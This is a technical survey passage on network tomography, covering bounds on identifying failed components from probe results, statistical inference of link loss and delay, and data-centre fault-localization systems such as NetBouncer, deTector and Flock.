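For 100 components and at most two faults, there are $1 + 100 + 4{,}950 = 5{,}051$ possible fault sets. Twelve probes have 4,096 possible sets of results and thirteen have 8,192, so the operator needs at least thirteen probes to distinguish every fault set. The operator would need at least seven probes for at most one fault, and at least eighteen for at most three.

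These numbers are small compared with the 100 independent probes needed to determine 100 delays, but only because the number of faults is limited. If any number of components may fail, there are $2^{100}$ possible fault sets and the minimum is again 100 probes. Each component then needs a probe that crosses no other, because all the others might have failed.

Counting gives a minimum number of probes, but more may be needed in practice. For example, if two components can fail at once, no component's code can contain all the 1s of another's, because a fault in the first would then mask a fault in the second. The network's layout and routing rules exclude many more combinations of codes.

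### How routing rules limit the codes

Bartolini and colleagues calculate the maximum number of components in which a single fault can be identified with $m$ probes. Any component that is $k$-identifiable is also 1-identifiable, so the same limits apply when several faults are possible. If the probes can take any route of any length, the limit is $2^m - 1$, one component for each non-zero code. With eight probes, a single fault could then be identified in any of 255 components. But half of the 256 codes have a 1 for any given probe, so each probe would have to cross 128 components.

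Most networks also route consistently, meaning that two paths that share two nodes follow the same route between them. Shortest-path routing has this property if it always breaks ties in the same way. Each of the other probes can then join a given path at most once and leave it at most once. The code changes only where a probe joins or leaves, so a path has at most $2(m-1)$ different codes. For eight probes, this reduces the maximum per path from 128 to 14.

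The limit for the whole network comes from counting places. Eight paths with 14 useful places each have 112 places in total. A component takes one place if only one probe crosses it and two if two probes do, so a design fits the most components by using those with the fewest crossings first. Eight components with one crossing take 8 places, and 28 with two crossings take 56. The remaining 48 places are enough for 16 components with three crossings, which brings the limit to 52 components.

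The table gives the corresponding limits for eight probes under four routing rules, calculated from the paper's formulas with no restriction on path length.

| Rule for the routes | Most components with an identifiable single fault |
|---|---|
| Any route | 255 |
| Consistent within each half of a path | 89 |
| Consistent along the whole path | 52 |
| Consistent, with one end point shared by all paths | 15 |

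The second rule describes fat-tree networks, a common layout in data centres. Packets travel up to a core switch and back down, and two paths between the same pair of lower switches may use different core switches. These irregular routes make the network harder to describe but give its components more distinct codes.

The last rule applies to a company that monitors only the connections between one server and its clients. These paths form a tree. If a component has only one branch below it and no path ends there, it has the same code as the next component down. The best tree splits in two at every fork, which gives $2m-1$ components. For a company with several servers, the limit is highest when the clients are divided evenly among them.

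Networks can reach some of these limits. Bartolini and colleagues construct a "half-grid" in which eight consistent paths, each eight nodes long, identify a fault in any of 36 nodes. Each path has one node that no other path visits, and each of the 28 pairs of paths crosses at one node. For eight paths of that length, 36 is the maximum. They leave open which networks in general reach the limit for consistent routing.

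### Control over the probes' routes

Ma and colleagues compare three degrees of control that monitors may have over their probes:

- **Arbitrary routes**, which may contain loops and return to the same monitor. These require source routing, in which the sender prescribes the route, or a central controller that programs the switches.
- **Loop-free routes** between two different monitors. Some networks that forward packets by label already support these.
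- **Default routes**, which the network's own routing protocol chooses. These are available everywhere.

They illustrate the difference with three monitors and four other nodes, $v_1$ to $v_4$. The default routes cross $v_1$ alone, $v_4$ alone, and $v_2$ and $v_4$ together. A single fault in $v_1$, $v_2$ or $v_4$ is identifiable, but no probe tests $v_3$. If two or more nodes may fail at once, $v_2$ is no longer identifiable, because when $v_4$ fails, the only probe that crosses $v_2$ fails whether or not $v_2$ works.

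Loop-free control adds three routes: one through $v_3$ alone, one through $v_2$ and $v_3$, and one through $v_2$ and $v_1$. All four nodes are then identifiable as long as no more than three fail. If $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ have all failed, the probes cannot show whether $v_2$ has failed too, because every loop-free route through $v_2$ crosses one of the other three. A loop from a monitor to $v_2$ and straight back resolves this last ambiguity.

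If probes can take arbitrary routes, a node is $k$-identifiable if and only if the failure of fewer than $k$ other nodes cannot cut it off from all the monitors. The monitors can find the first failed node on a route by sending each probe a little further along it and back. Standard algorithms compute the smallest number of failures that would cut a node off, so an operator can check the condition without listing fault sets.

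For loop-free routes, a similar calculation gives each node's limit to within one fault. For default routes, the operator instead looks for the smallest group of other nodes that includes at least one node from every probe through the given node. If that whole group failed, no probe could show whether the given node had failed too. Finding the exact size of this group is NP-hard. But a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the node that lies on the most probes not yet covered, gave the same upper limit as the exact calculation on every random network in the companion report, *Failure Localization Capability* (2020).

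Ma and colleagues then simulated 200 random networks with 20 nodes and an average of 51 links, placing two monitors at random in each. With up to two simultaneous faults, default routes identified the state of almost none of the other nodes, loop-free routes about half, and arbitrary routes nearly all. Using ten monitors improved all three results, partly because more nodes were next to a monitor. To be identifiable whatever else fails, a node needs to be next to one monitor if routes are arbitrary and two if they are loop-free.

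The differences persisted on maps of real networks, where many regions connect to the rest through only a few nodes. One map, with 355 nodes and 483 links, was almost a tree, and adding monitors there helped only slightly. A node that was not next to a monitor often became untestable after one other failure. Ma and colleagues recommend controllable routes as an effective way to locate faults when operators cannot put a monitor at every node.

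### Trees, grids and connectivity

Galesi and Ranjbar (2022) prove in *Tight bounds to localize failure nodes on trees, grids and through embeddings* that no placement of monitors makes a tree more than 1-identifiable. For example, when probes run from the root to the leaves, every probe that reaches a node has already crossed the node above it. If the upper node fails, the probes cannot show whether the lower one has failed too.

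Two-dimensional grids do slightly better. Galesi and Ranjbar show that a grid with monitors at any four nodes is at least 1-identifiable and at most 2-identifiable. A grid with fewer than eight monitors cannot always be made 2-identifiable.

The upper limit comes from the corners, which have only two neighbours each. An earlier version of the work, *Tight bounds for maximal identifiability of failure nodes in Boolean network tomography* (2017), gives the general argument. Let $u$ be a node with the fewest neighbours, and let $\delta$ be the number of its neighbours. If they all fail, every probe through $u$ fails whether or not $u$ works. The probes therefore cannot distinguish the set of $\delta$ failed neighbours from the set of $\delta + 1$ nodes that also includes $u$, so the network is not $(\delta+1)$-identifiable.

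This argument assumes that no probe tests a node by itself. Ma and colleagues allow such probes, so in their model a node next to a monitor can remain identifiable however many other nodes fail.

Monitors can locate more simultaneous faults in grids with more dimensions. According to the 2017 version, a $d$-dimensional grid with $2d$ monitors is at least $(d-1)$-identifiable. A five-dimensional grid with four nodes along each side has 1,024 nodes, so ten monitors would be enough to locate any four simultaneous faults. But the grid would need 3,840 links, while a tree with the same number of nodes needs 1,023. Few operators would build such a grid just for diagnosis, though the authors also propose adding links to existing networks to make them more like one.

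For networks of any shape, the limit depends on how many nodes must fail to block every probe. In *Vertex-Connectivity Measures for Node Failure Identification in Boolean Network Tomography*, Galesi, Ranjbar and Zito (2018) consider probes that run from one group of monitored nodes to another. If $s$ failures can separate the two groups, they block every probe, and any further fault does not change the results. The network is therefore at most $s$-identifiable. If at least $\kappa$ failures are needed to disconnect the network and each group contains at least $\kappa$ nodes, the network is at least $(\kappa-2)$-identifiable.

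With additive measurements, controlled routes and at least three monitors, a fixed degree of connectivity was enough to determine every link's delay, however many links were slow. Locating failures requires more connectivity for each additional simultaneous fault, because failed components block the probes that would test other components.

### The smallest explanation and its risks

Most early methods did not require a unique answer. Duffield's method looked for the smallest set of failures that would explain the results, and the system of Kompella and colleagues later did the same. This approach always produces a diagnosis, even in networks where very little is identifiable.

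The diagnosis may still be wrong. Ma and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the components in the smallest set have failed or that the rest are working. In the seven-component network, suppose that probe 1 passes and probes 2 and 3 fail. The pass clears components 4 to 7, so the fault could be in component 3 alone, in any two of components 1, 2 and 3, or in all three. The smallest set contains only component 3, but components 1 and 2 could have failed while component 3 works.

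The accuracy of this guess depends on how often the components fail. If each one is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, the smallest explanation is correct in about 97% of such cases. If component 3 is instead down only 0.01% of the time, a fault in component 3 alone is about as likely as a double fault in components 1 and 2, so the smallest explanation is wrong about half the time. A power supply shared by components 1 and 2 would make the double fault even more likely. Ma and colleagues mention shared power and cooling in data centres as sources of such correlated failures, and cite evidence that simultaneous failures are more common than one might expect. Bartolini and colleagues describe a later method, by Nguyen and Thiran, that looks for the most likely fault set instead of the smallest.

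If a network is $k$-identifiable and no more than $k$ components have failed, the smallest fault set that fits the results is always the true one. The true set also fits, so the smallest fitting set can be no larger, and two different sets of at most $k$ faults cannot both fit. This guarantee depends on the limit $k$, which the operator has to justify from knowledge of how the components fail. Some results determine a component's state without any such limit. If only probe 3 fails in the seven-component network, the other two probes show that every component except component 1 is working, so component 1 must be faulty.

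A violation of the limit may also go unnoticed. In the seven-component network, every possible set of results matches either no fault or exactly one, so the three probes can never show that two components have failed. If components 1 and 2 both failed, a fourth probe that crosses only component 3 would pass, which would rule out component 3 and expose the double fault.

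## Random losses and repeated measurements

The pass-or-fail model gives each component a single state for the whole round of tests, so it does not fit a link that drops one packet in ten. For such a link, the unknown is its pass rate, a probability that takes many repetitions to estimate. Those repetitions give an average for each path and also show which results tend to occur together. These correlations can identify quantities that the averages alone do not.

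### One probe, two receivers

A source sends packets over a shared link to a router, which has one link to receiver A and another to receiver B. Let the pass rates be $\alpha_1$ for the shared link, $\alpha_2$ for A's link and $\alpha_3$ for B's. *Statistical inverse problems in active network tomography* (Lawrence, Michailidis and Nair, 2007) uses this network to compare two ways of probing.

If the source probes one receiver at a time, the analyst learns how often probes reach A and how often they reach B:

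$$p_1 = \alpha_1\alpha_2, \qquad p_2 = \alpha_1\alpha_3.$$

These are two equations for three unknowns. If $p_1 = 0.72$ and $p_2 = 0.45$, the shared link might be perfect, with all the losses on the separate links to A and B. Or the shared link might have a pass rate of 0.72, in which case A's link would be perfect and B's would have a pass rate of 0.625.

With multicast, the source sends a single packet and the router copies it to both receivers. Both copies then depend on the same crossing of the shared link, and the analyst can also count how often a probe reaches A and B together, $p_{12} = \alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3$. This third equation gives

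$$\alpha_1 = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_{12}}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{p_{12}}{p_2}, \qquad \alpha_3 = \frac{p_{12}}{p_1}.$$

If $p_{12} = 0.36$, the shared link's pass rate is $0.72 \times 0.45 / 0.36 = 0.9$, and the other two links' pass rates are 0.8 and 0.5.

Out of 10,000 probes, about 3,600 reach both receivers, 3,600 reach only A, 900 reach only B and 1,900 reach neither. The 4,500 probes that reach B must have crossed the shared link, so their arrival at B confirms that they reached the router, as a monitor there would. Any of them that failed to reach A were lost on A's own link. Since 3,600 of the 4,500 reached A, that link's pass rate is 0.8.

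Copied probes matter most when the receivers can receive probes but not send them. If A and B could also probe each other, and each link had the same pass rate in both directions, they would measure $\alpha_2\alpha_3 = 0.4$. The formula for a three-armed star would then give $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.45 / 0.4} = 0.9$ again.

Copying every probe to every receiver produces unwieldy data in a larger tree. With eleven receivers, each probe has $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible sets of results. Lawrence and colleagues report that sending each probe to a smaller group of receivers is enough to identify the loss rates, provided that the groups together cover every receiver and at least one probe splits into copies at every interior router. For one tree with eleven receivers, five pairs and one single receiver are enough. Another plan for that tree uses two groups of four, one pair and one single receiver,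 but it fails because no probe splits at one of the routers, so losses just above that router can't be separated from those just below it.

Some network operators have turned off multicast for security reasons. Testers can imitate it by sending separate packets in quick succession, hoping the packets meet the same conditions on the shared link.

When several kinds of probe are available, the best mix depends on the pass rates, which the tester does not yet know. In *Online Experimental Design for Network Tomography*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recalculate the best mix from the current estimates as results come in, then send whichever kind of probe is furthest below its target share. For ordinary probes in a star, they prove that the shortfall from the best possible design shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ probes. The method assumes that the probes can identify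 every link, so it saves time but does not help when the probes give too few equations.

### When links fail together

The formula for the shared link requires the three links to lose packets independently. Suppose the shared link loses nothing and the links to A and B have pass rates of 0.72 and 0.45. If losses were independent, a probe would reach both receivers $0.72 \times 0.45 = 32.4\%$ of the time. But some overloaded equipment affects both links at once, so they tend to work at the same times, and a probe reaches both receivers 36% of the time. The receivers now record the same proportions as before, so the formula again gives the shared link a pass rate of 0.9, even though its true pass rate is 1.

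The opposite dependence is easier to notice. If the two links tend to fail at different times, probes reach both receivers less than 32.4% of the time, and the formula gives the shared link an impossible pass rate above 1. Lawrence and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat loss rates as constant during a few minutes of probing. They are less confident that losses on different links are independent, and note that the pattern of dependence varies between networks.

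### Variances without means

Copied probes do not identify average link delays in the same way. If the shared link to the router has delay $X_1$, and the links from the router to receivers A and B have delays $X_2$ and $X_3$, the receivers record $Y_1 = X_1 + X_2$ and $Y_2 = X_1 + X_3$. Adding 1 millisecond to the shared link's delay and subtracting 1 millisecond from each of the other two leaves both totals unchanged for every probe.

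The variances are a different matter. Only the shared link can make the two totals rise and fall together, so if the links vary independently,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \operatorname{Var}(X_1).$$

If the totals have variances of 13 and 10 and a covariance of 9, the shared link has variance 9, and the other two have $13 - 9 = 4$ and $10 - 9 = 1$. The operator can tell which link's delay varies most, but not the average delay on any link. For packet loss, the operator can recover the averages too, because a pass-or-fail result has only one unknown, the pass rate, which determines both its mean and its variance.

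*Network Loss Inference with Second Order Statistics of End-to-End Flows* (Nguyen and Thiran, 2007) uses this idea without multicast. The method divides time into slots, sends 1,000 ordinary probes along each path in each slot, and takes the logarithm of the share that arrives. A congested link has a high loss rate in some slots and a low one in others, and each change simultaneously affects every path that crosses the link. The covariance between two paths' logarithms is then the sum of the variances of the links they share.

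Their smallest example has one source, three paths and five links. Path 1 crosses links 1 and 2, path 2 crosses links 1, 3 and 4, and path 3 crosses links 1, 3 and 5. The average losses on three paths cannot determine the loss rates of five links. But paths 1 and 2 share only link 1, so their covariance is that link's variance. Paths 2 and 3 share links 1 and 3, so subtracting link 1's variance from their covariance gives link 3's variance. The variances of the three paths then give the variances of links 2, 4 and 5.

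Nguyen and Thiran prove that this works for any network and any number of monitors, provided that the routes stay fixed and no two paths meet, separate and meet again. Links that always appear together still count as one.

Operators usually want loss rates, however, and estimating them from variances requires another assumption. Nguyen and Thiran assume that links with higher average loss also have more variable loss, a pattern they observed on 17,200 paths across PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. Their method ranks links by variance and sets their loss to zero, starting with the lowest, until ordinary linear equations can determine the loss on the rest. A link that lost a steady 5% of its packets would have almost no variance, so the method could wrongly set its loss to zero.

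In simulations on six network maps with 10% of links congested, the method found between 87% and 96% of the congested links. Between 3% and 6% of the links it reported were not congested. Its accuracy fell as the share of congested links rose towards 25%, because it then had to set the loss rates of some congested links to zero. *Netscope*, a later technique that combines averages and covariances differently, found 94% of the lossy links in a simulation with 4,000 links, a fifth of them lossy, at a false positive rate of 16%.

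Nguyen and Thiran also ran their method for a day on 381 PlanetLab hosts, where nobody knew the true loss rates. They estimated link losses from half the paths and used them to predict losses on the other half. More than 95% of the predictions were within half a percentage point. This test is weaker evidence than the simulations, because a method that puts a loss on the wrong link still predicts correctly for every path that crosses both that link and the right one.

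The length of a time slot is a compromise, because fluctuations average out if the slot is too long and chance dominates if it is too short. Zarifzadeh, Gowdagere and Dovrolis (2012), in *Range Tomography*, give the example of a link that drops 1% of packets at random. A thousand probes should lose about ten, with a standard deviation of about three, so two paths through the link could easily lose seven and thirteen. An exact method might then wrongly infer a second bad link to explain the difference. Zarifzadeh and colleagues instead group paths with similar losses and report a range for the link those paths share. If three paths that share a link lose 5%, 7% and 15%, their method might assign the shared link a loss of 5–7% and look for another bad link on the third path.

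### Whole delay distributions

An operator might want to know more than the variance of a link's delay, such as how often the delay exceeds some limit. *Network Tomography: Identifiability and Fourier Domain Estimation* (Chen, Cao and Bu, 2007) proves that copied probes determine the entire shape of each link's delay distribution, leaving only its position unknown.

The proof uses the characteristic function $\phi_X(u) = E[e^{iuX}]$, which determines a distribution completely. For the network with two receivers and independent links, the joint characteristic function of the two totals is

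$$\phi_Y(u, v) = \phi_1(u + v)\,\phi_2(u)\,\phi_3(v).$$

If a second set of link distributions $\phi'_j$ gives the same results, let $\psi_j = \log(\phi_j/\phi'_j)$. Near zero, where these logarithms are well defined, it follows that

$$\psi_1(u + v) + \psi_2(u) + \psi_3(v) = 0.$$

Each $\psi_j$ is zero at the origin. Setting $v = 0$ gives $\psi_2 = -\psi_1$, and setting $u = 0$ gives $\psi_3 = -\psi_1$, so

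$$\psi_1(u + v) = \psi_1(u) + \psi_1(v).$$

The only continuous functions with this property are linear, and adding a linear term to the logarithm of a characteristic function only shifts the distribution. The two sets can therefore differ only by a constant $b$ that is added to the delay on the shared link and subtracted from the delay on each of the other links.

The theorem requires finite average delays and a technical condition to extend the result beyond the neighbourhood of zero. Poisson and normal distributions satisfy the condition. Chen, Cao and Bu also construct distributions that violate it and cannot be identified from the probes. Their result extends to any multicast tree in which every interior router has at least two branches.

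Outside knowledge can determine the missing constant. Packets that arrive at an empty queue do not wait, so if every queue is empty some of the time, the smallest queueing delay on each link is zero. Shifting a link's delays by any nonzero constant would change that minimum. Vardi's Poisson assumption likewise supplied outside knowledge about traffic flows.

### How often a link fails, and when

Repeated measurements also help when paths are only recorded as passing or failing. If two paths usually fail in the same intervals, a shared component is the more likely cause, while failures at different times suggest separate components. Suzuki, Nikolopoulos and Argyraki illustrate this in *Fault Detection in Data Center Networks*. But we can know how often a component fails without knowing whether it failed in a particular interval.

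Ghita, Karakus and colleagues (2011) encountered this distinction when a large European Internet provider asked for help monitoring the networks to which it hands over traffic. In *Shifting Network Tomography Toward A Practical Goal*, they argue that the provider should estimate how often each link is congested, because the measurements determine that frequency under weaker assumptions.

In their example, path P crosses links 1 and 2, path Q crosses links 1 and 3, and path R crosses links 3 and 4. If all three paths are congested in the same interval, any of eight sets of links could be responsible. But over many intervals, the analyst can measure the share in which P is good, the share in which Q is good, and the share in which both are good. If links become congested independently, multiplying the first two shares and dividing by the third gives the share of intervals in which link 1 is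 good. The formula is the same as for copied probes, with time intervals in place of packets.

The calculation can allow for some links failing together. If links 2 and 3 may be correlated, the analyst treats the probability that both are good as a fifth unknown. Q and R are both good only when links 1, 3 and 4 are all good, so dividing the share of intervals in which Q and R are both good by the share in which R is good still gives the probability that link 1 is good. Other combinations of paths determine the remaining four unknowns. The analyst must know in advance which links might be correlated. Ghita and colleagues allow for any correlation within a provider's network but none between providers.

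Even this freedom has limits. If links 1 and 4 could fail together and so could links 2 and 3, the failure of either pair would take down all three paths, so the analyst could not tell how often each pair failed.

Ghita and colleagues studied both questions by simulating congestion on a real map from the provider, with about 2,000 links and 1,500 paths. When three methods tried to identify the congested links in each interval, detection rates fell as low as 68%, and up to 47% of the links a method identified were not congested. Their method for estimating how often each link is congested came within 0.1 of the true probability for 80% of links in the hardest scenario, in which links were correlated and conditions changed over time. An earlier method did so for 65%.

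The simulation drew the troubled links' congestion probabilities at random between 0 and 1, so a typical troubled link was congested about half the time. An error of 0.1 is tolerable for such a link, but an estimate with that error would be useless for a link congested 2% of the time.

Even if the provider knew the frequencies exactly, it could not always tell which links were congested in a particular interval. Suppose link 1 alone is congested 80% of the time, and links 1 and 2 together 10% of the time. When P and Q are congested and R is good, link 1 must be congested, but link 2 may or may not be. The best guess is that link 2 is fine, which is wrong in one out of nine such intervals. Diagnosis is even harder when a normally reliable link suddenly fails, because its good record makes the correct explanation seem less likely. The provider could therefore learn which partner network is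 often congested, but might not be able to prove which one caused a customer's outage on a given afternoon.

### What a trained model adds

Recent methods replace explicit assumptions with patterns that a neural network learns from data. Hu and colleagues' model, DeepNT, predicts the performance of unmeasured paths. It estimates the network's layout, samples several possible routes between two nodes, and combines what it has learned about the nodes along them. Training favours layouts with few links that keep the measured pairs connected. It also penalizes any prediction that going directly between two nodes takes longer than going through a third. Hu and colleagues report that DeepNT predicts performance and reconstructs layouts better than earlier models on real and synthetic networks.

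The penalty on detours can rule out impossible answers because it rests on a fact about networks that choose the best route. In the network with two receivers, suppose the delay from the source is 10 milliseconds to A and 8 to B, and delays are the same in both directions. The delay between A and B must then be between 2 and 18 milliseconds. The rule that no link delay can be negative gives the same range. Any more precise prediction a model makes for this pair comes from its training, because the measurements would be the same for every value in the range.

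*PLATONT* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hidden state more directly, with a model that estimates link performance, traffic flows and the network's layout. The paper reports higher accuracy than existing methods on all three tasks, with synthetic and real data. It acknowledges that the measurement matrix usually has too low a rank to determine the links, so the solution needs "additional regularization or learning priors".

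A learned prior of this kind does not remove the ambiguity. A trained model normally gives one output for each set of measurements, so it gives the same answer for two observationally equivalent states and is wrong about at least one. If 90% of such cases in the training data came from the first state and the rest from a rarer fault, a model that always chose the first state would score 90% on similar test data and miss every instance of the fault.

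New kinds of measurement can reveal more about a network. *PLATONT* treats delay, loss and bandwidth as different views of one underlying condition, and trains a model to form similar internal representations of measurements taken from the same part of the network at about the same time. If congestion causes both loss and delay, loss data may show which of two links is slow when delay data alone cannot. This inference is valid only when loss and delay occur together. A damaged cable can lose packets without delaying the rest, and a model trained only on congestion may then wrongly report a slow link.

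## Partial, selective and malicious faults in real networks

Most of the results so far assume that a faulty component treats every packet alike, so that faults affect probes and users' traffic in the same way. Data centres are good places to test this assumption, because one company owns every switch, knows the layout and can choose the probes' routes. The open Internet is less favourable. Ghita and colleagues blamed the inaccuracy of pass-or-fail diagnosis there on the difficulty of the problem, not on the algorithms they tried.

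### Faults that spare most packets

A partial or "gray" failure leaves a component working for most packets. A damaged link may drop one packet in a hundred while the switches at both ends report it as healthy. Even losses this small can slow applications. *Passive Realtime Datacenter Fault Detection and Localization* (Roy, Zeng and colleagues) cites a case in which two links corrupted 1% of their packets and an application's 99th-percentile delay (the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) rose 4.5-fold.

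Parallel routes make these faults harder to find. Data centres spread traffic over many equally short routes, and each switch picks one by applying a formula to the packet's addresses and port numbers. A ping between two servers therefore tests only the route that its own header happens to select. Zeng, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Measuring and Troubleshooting Large Operational Multipath Networks with Gray Box Testing*, treat this as the problem of a collector who draws coupons at random until the set is complete. With $N$ equally likely routes, the expected number of different headers needed to test all of them is

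$$N\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}\right).$$

For 16 routes this is about 54. The operator needs about 75 headers to be 90% sure of testing every route, and about 110 to be 99% sure.

A selective failure drops only packets with certain headers. *SDNProbe*, by Ke, Hsiao and Kim, gives the example of a forwarding rule that covers a block of 65,536 addresses but fails for only one of them. Probes to any other address in the block will pass, however often the operator repeats them. A pass therefore shows only that the components on the path work for packets like the probe, whereas in the pass-or-fail model it showed that they work. In effect, each component has a separate hidden state for every kind of packet it handles, and each probe tests one kind.

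### One healthy path through every switch

NetBouncer is a system that Microsoft ran in its Azure data centres to locate partial failures. Tan, Jin and colleagues (*NetBouncer*) designed it for Clos networks, in which servers connect to a bottom layer of switches and each layer connects only to the layers directly above and below.

To send a probe, a server wraps one packet inside another and addresses the outer packet to a switch in the top layer. The switch removes the wrapping and sends the inner packet back to the server. Only one route leads from a server up to a given top switch, so the operator knows which links each probe crosses. Each server counts the returns from its own probes, so a crashed server leaves a gap in the data instead of apparent packet losses.

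NetBouncer assumes that links lose packets independently, so pass rates multiply along a path. Bouncing probes only off the top layer requires far fewer probes, but every probe through a middle switch then crosses one link below it and one above. This leaves one independent equation too few to determine the pass rates of those links, the same shortage as in networks with two monitors. If a switch has two links on each side, for example, pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8 below and 0.9 and 0.8 above give the same results on all four paths as 1 and 0.889 below and 0.81 and 0.72 above.

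Tan and colleagues replace the missing equation with the constraint that no pass rate can exceed 1. Suppose one lower link and one upper link are loss-free. Raising the lower links' rates and reducing the upper links' rates to match would put the loss-free lower link above 1, and the opposite change would put the loss-free upper link above 1, so only the true rates are possible. They prove that probing every path from the servers to the top layer determines every link's pass rate if and only if at least one loss-free path crosses each switch. If a link is lossy, the loss-free paths through the switches at its two ends supply loss-free links above and below it. A probe that crosses those links and the lossy one then loses packets only on the lossy one.

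If no loss-free path crosses a switch, NetBouncer reports the switch itself as faulty and leaves it out of the remaining calculation. It could therefore misreport a good switch surrounded by bad ones, but this is unlikely because hundreds or thousands of probed paths usually cross each switch.

Operators can check the condition for each switch from the probe results, so relying on it is safer than assuming a limit on the number of faults. The check is still approximate, because a path that loses 0.1% of its packets will deliver every packet in a batch of 100 about nine times in ten, and so usually look loss-free.

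### Inferring loss rates from inconsistent data

Even with enough equations, the measured rates are rarely exactly consistent. The servers probe different paths at slightly different times, send only a few hundred packets along each, and sometimes lose packets in their own software. In one production case, three paths through the same bad link had pass rates of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.39. An ordinary least-squares fit gave the bad link a pass rate of 0.406, but it also gave a healthy link a rate of 0.965, because treating that link as lossy helped to account for the small differences between the paths.

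NetBouncer therefore looks for the pass rates between 0 and 1 that minimize

$$\sum_j \Bigl(y_j - \prod_{i \in j} x_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i x_i(1 - x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the pass rate of link $i$, and $y_j$ is the measured pass rate of path $j$. The first sum measures how badly the rates fit the data. The second is zero when every link either works perfectly or drops everything, and largest when every link drops half its packets. It tends to push the pass rates of nearly perfect links up to 1 and assign the remaining loss to a few bad links. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum. A high value can hide real faults, and a low one can produce false reports of faults. Like the search for sparse solutions, the method assumes that most links are healthy.

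Tan and colleagues tested NetBouncer on a simulated network with about 83,000 links and ten faulty switches. Faulty links dropped between 2% and 100% of packets, and healthy ones dropped up to 0.1%. With 1% of links faulty, NetBouncer made no mistakes. With 10% faulty, it missed an average of 0.3 faulty links per run and wrongly reported an average of 0.2 healthy ones as faulty. When they turned off the separate check for faulty switches, NetBouncer missed more than 120 faulty links at every fault level, because the equations around those switches had no unique solution.

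The paper reports on three years of use in Azure. Gray failures had previously lasted hours to days, and NetBouncer cut detection time to minutes. In one incident, a top-layer switch silently dropped about 15% of the packets on one link. Pingmesh had traced the fault to that layer but not to a specific switch. NetBouncer analyses its results in five-minute rounds, which suits lasting faults like this one better than the brief link outages that Wei and colleagues recorded.

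Tan and colleagues report that NetBouncer produced no false positives in production and missed only a few faults. The first claim depends on what counts as a fault, because NetBouncer flagged some working links when a software bug in certain switches lowered the time-to-live counter by two instead of one. The count of missed faults includes only those found in some other way. One was a selective failure, in which a wrongly configured switch dropped packets for a very small set of addresses. NetBouncer probed a wide range of addresses, so the few failures barely affected its averages. One of the two main limitations Tan and colleagues name is the system's assumption that probes experience the same failures as real applications.

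### Designing the set of probes

NetBouncer probes every path to the top layer and uses the redundancy to guard against bad data. *deTector* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) instead looks for a small set of paths that is still $k$-identifiable. Its algorithm starts with all links in one group. Each path it adds splits a group into the links on the path and the links off it, and the algorithm favours paths that split the most groups. Once every link has its own group, any single fault is identifiable. To handle double faults, the algorithm adds an imaginary link for each pair of real links and gives it the OR of their codes.

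In a network built from 64-port switches, the algorithm chose 61,440 of about 4.3 billion possible paths, compared with a theoretical minimum of 52,428. Peng and colleagues then simulated a smaller network to compare using extra probes to cover each link several times with using them to make the faults easier to distinguish.

| Design of the probe set | Paths | Faulty links found, 1 failure | Faulty links found, 50 failures |
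|---|---|---|---|
| Each link on at least one path | 729 | 31% | 29% |
| Each link on at least three paths | 2,187 | 68% | 70% |
| Any single fault identifiable | 1,269 | 95% | 90% |
| Any two faults identifiable | 1,512 | 99% | 96% |

Designs chosen for identifiability found far more faults than triple coverage did, with far fewer paths. They also handled many more failures than they were guaranteed to, because the network divides into parts that share no links. When fifty failures were scattered across the network, a single part seldom had more than one or two.

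Partial loss also required a change in diagnosis, because a link that drops only some packets may lose some probes and deliver others. deTector therefore doesn't clear a link after one successful probe. It calculates the share of probed paths through each link that lost packets, and by default treats a link as suspect only if that share is above 60%. Among the suspect links, it repeatedly picks the one that explains the most losses.

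On a testbed with 20 switches, deTector needed 7,200 probes a minute to find 98% of faults with 1% false positives. Pingmesh needed 35,100, and NetNORAD, a similar system from Facebook, needed 20,700. The figures for Pingmesh and NetNORAD include the extra probes they use to locate a fault after detecting it.

Tan and colleagues got much worse results when they simulated deTector's diagnosis method themselves. With 0.1% of links faulty, it missed about 190 faulty links and reported about 6,000 healthy ones as faulty. Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% removed nearly all the false reports but not the misses. The simulation included ten faulty switches, which a method that looks for the fewest bad links handles poorly, because every link on a faulty switch may be bad. It tested only deTector's diagnosis, not its choice of paths.

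Neither system can vary its probes freely. Peng and colleagues change addresses, port numbers and priority markings to catch selective failures, but wrapping the packets limits the range of destination addresses. Their probes also use UDP, while most data-centre traffic uses TCP, so they may miss faults that affect only TCP.

### Combining probes with users' traffic

Users' own packets have the right headers by definition, and there are a great many of them. Their disadvantage is that the operator often knows only which routes a packet might have taken. Harsh, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Flock*, include this uncertainty in a probability model. Suppose a flow (the packets of one connection) could have taken any of $w$ routes with equal probability, and $r$ of its $t$ packets were lost. For any proposed set of failed links, the model gives this result a probability proportional to

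$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} q_i^{\,r}(1-q_i)^{t-r},$$

where $q_i$ is a high loss rate if route $i$ contains a failed link and a low one if it does not. Flock looks for the set of failures that makes all the observations together most probable, building it up one link at a time.

Harsh and colleagues simulated networks in which one to eight links silently dropped between 0.1% and 1% of packets. They compared Flock with their own versions of NetBouncer and 007, an earlier system that traces the routes of flows that lost packets. The table gives F-scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of reported links that are faulty with the share of faulty links that the method reports.

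| Data | Flock | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Bounced probes | 0.87 | 0.84 (NetBouncer) |
| Flows with losses, routes traced | 0.93 | 0.61 (007) |
| Bounced probes and ordinary traffic | 0.93 | – |
| All three of these | 0.98 | – |
| Bounced probes and all traffic, routes recorded by switches | 0.99 | 0.88 (NetBouncer) |

The bounced-probe scores come from the larger of two sets of probes. With a quarter as many probes, Flock scored 0.5 and NetBouncer 0.27. These faults were also milder than those in NetBouncer's own simulation, where loss rates started at 2%. Even so, adding ordinary traffic improved Flock's diagnosis more than switching algorithms on the same probes did.

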